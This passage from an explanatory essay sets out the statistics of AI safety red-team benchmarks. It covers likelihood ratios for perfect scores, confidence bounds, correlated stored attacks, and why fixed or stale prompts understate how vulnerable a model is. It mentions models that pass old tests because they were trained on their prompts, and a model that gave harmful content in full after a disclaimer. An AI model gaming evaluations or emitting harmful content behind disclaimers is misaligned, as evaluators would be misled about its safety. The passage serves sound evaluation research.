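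A regression test stops being useful when a model can pass it even if it has lost the behaviour the test was meant to check. If a developer trains on the test's prompts, the model may keep refusing them even after an update has weakened its refusals in general. A change of policy can also make the test grade responses incorrectly.

### What a clean result says about safety

A claim of safety is about how often a model would cause harm, so it needs a different calculation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test without a single failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either risky, with a failure rate of p₁ per prompt, or acceptable, with a lower rate of p₀. If the prompts are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p₁)ⁿ for the risky model and (1 − p₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is

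[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence of safety.

On a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, a risky model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would get a perfect score 59 per cent of the time, and an acceptable model with a rate of 0.05 per cent would get one 77 per cent of the time. A perfect score is therefore 0.77 times as likely from the risky model as from the acceptable one. Someone who thought the model was equally likely to be either before the test should still put the chance that it is risky at about 44 per cent after a perfect score.

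The result is quite different for more common harms. In each pair of rates in the table, the acceptable model fails half as often as the risky one.

| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean responses | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

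How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur shows that if the two possibilities start out equally likely and releasing a risky model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should require the odds to fall by a factor of a hundred. AdvBench is too small to produce a drop that large, even in the first row.

A score of 519 out of 520 can be reassuring about a common harm but slightly worrying about a rare one. If the risky model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the acceptable model on 0.5 per cent, the risky model would be expected to fail about five of the 520, so one failure gives a ratio of 0.15 and favours the acceptable model. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one failure gives a ratio of 1.54 and favours the risky model.

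A test can also be too small to rank two models but large enough to provide useful evidence about one. If a model's failure rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, 520 responses without a failure cut the odds that it is the higher rate about fourteenfold. To detect the same difference between two models in 80 per cent of comparisons, a developer would need 4,670 prompts for each.

Evaluators who do not want to choose two rates in advance can report an upper bound instead. Zero failures in 520 prompts means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. Five failures in 500 would put the bound at about 2.1 per cent. Both bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test.

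Stored attacks usually contain less evidence than their number suggests, because many share an author or an approach. Kaur uses a standard correction in which the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts in each group of related ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The correction is only approximate for rare failures. It probably matters for Anthropic's 2022 attacks, since a small group of workers wrote most of them.

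### Why the rates must be those the test elicits

Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the prompts and on how the evaluators score the responses, as well as on the model. The calculation should therefore use how often this particular test would draw a harmful response from a risky model and from an acceptable one.

Suppose a risky new model fails 5 per cent of fresh attacks and an acceptable one fails 2.5 per cent. Developers have trained both to refuse the old attacks in a stored set of 520 prompts, so on those they fail only 0.01 and 0.005 per cent of the time. Using the failure rates for fresh attacks, passing all 520 prompts would appear to cut the odds that a model is the risky one by a factor of more than 700,000. Using the failure rates for the stored set, it multiplies those odds by 0.97, which is almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

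A high attack success rate does not make a test informative either. If an attack campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both risky and acceptable models, a failed campaign does not help distinguish them. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time against risky models and 10 per cent against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. A fixed test whose prompts succeed 0.1 per cent of the time against risky models and 0.05 per cent against acceptable ones would need about 4,400 prompts, all unsuccessful, to provide as much evidence. Each campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

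Kaur recommends estimating these rates by running the test on a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Laboratories often build such models but rarely report the result. The model whose failures supplied the prompts for an old red-team test is a poor reference. Its failure rate is 100 per cent because only prompts it failed on were kept, so the rate does not show how often the same prompts would expose a dangerous model trained years later.

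Test results are even weaker evidence about ordinary use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

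How often people make each kind of request also matters. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate. They multiply each failure rate by the frequency of such requests in a collection of real conversations. This gives about 1 harmful response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a proportionally larger gap than the one between the failure rates. The estimate assumes that models fail on real requests as often as on test prompts, but the real failure rates could be higher or lower.

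In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent mainly report the share of responses that pass or fail, and that 81 per cent test only for risks that the developers had defined in advance. A perfect score on such a test gives no information about kinds of harm that the developers did not think to include.

### Fixed prompts and testing adapted to the model

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that fixed prompts almost never worked on recent Anthropic models, while tests adapted to the model still exposed failures. If this holds more generally, a vulnerable new model will pass an old test almost as often as a robust one, so the likelihood ratio for a pass will stay close to 1.

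The age of the prompts probably matters as much as whether the set is fixed, because OpenAI's stored jailbreaks still worked well against models from the period they were written for.

New prompts can also change the ranking of models that look equally safe on old ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a fixed safety leaderboard with newly generated prompts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 all scored at least 93 per cent on the leaderboard and ranked in its top twelve. All five refused fewer than 70 per cent of the new prompts and fell into the bottom five.

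The age of the leaderboard's prompts may be only part of the explanation. The leaderboard's score is an average of nine tests, of which seven check whether a model refuses and two check whether its output is flagged as harmful, so a high average can hide a weakness in refusal. The new prompts may also be harder.

A fixed test can miss differences between models of different sizes, as results for Google's Gemma 3 show. On the leaderboard, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 93.3 per cent and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 92.2. On the new prompts, the smaller model scored 93.8 per cent and the larger one 85.5. The researchers also read responses to a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model would add an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content in full.
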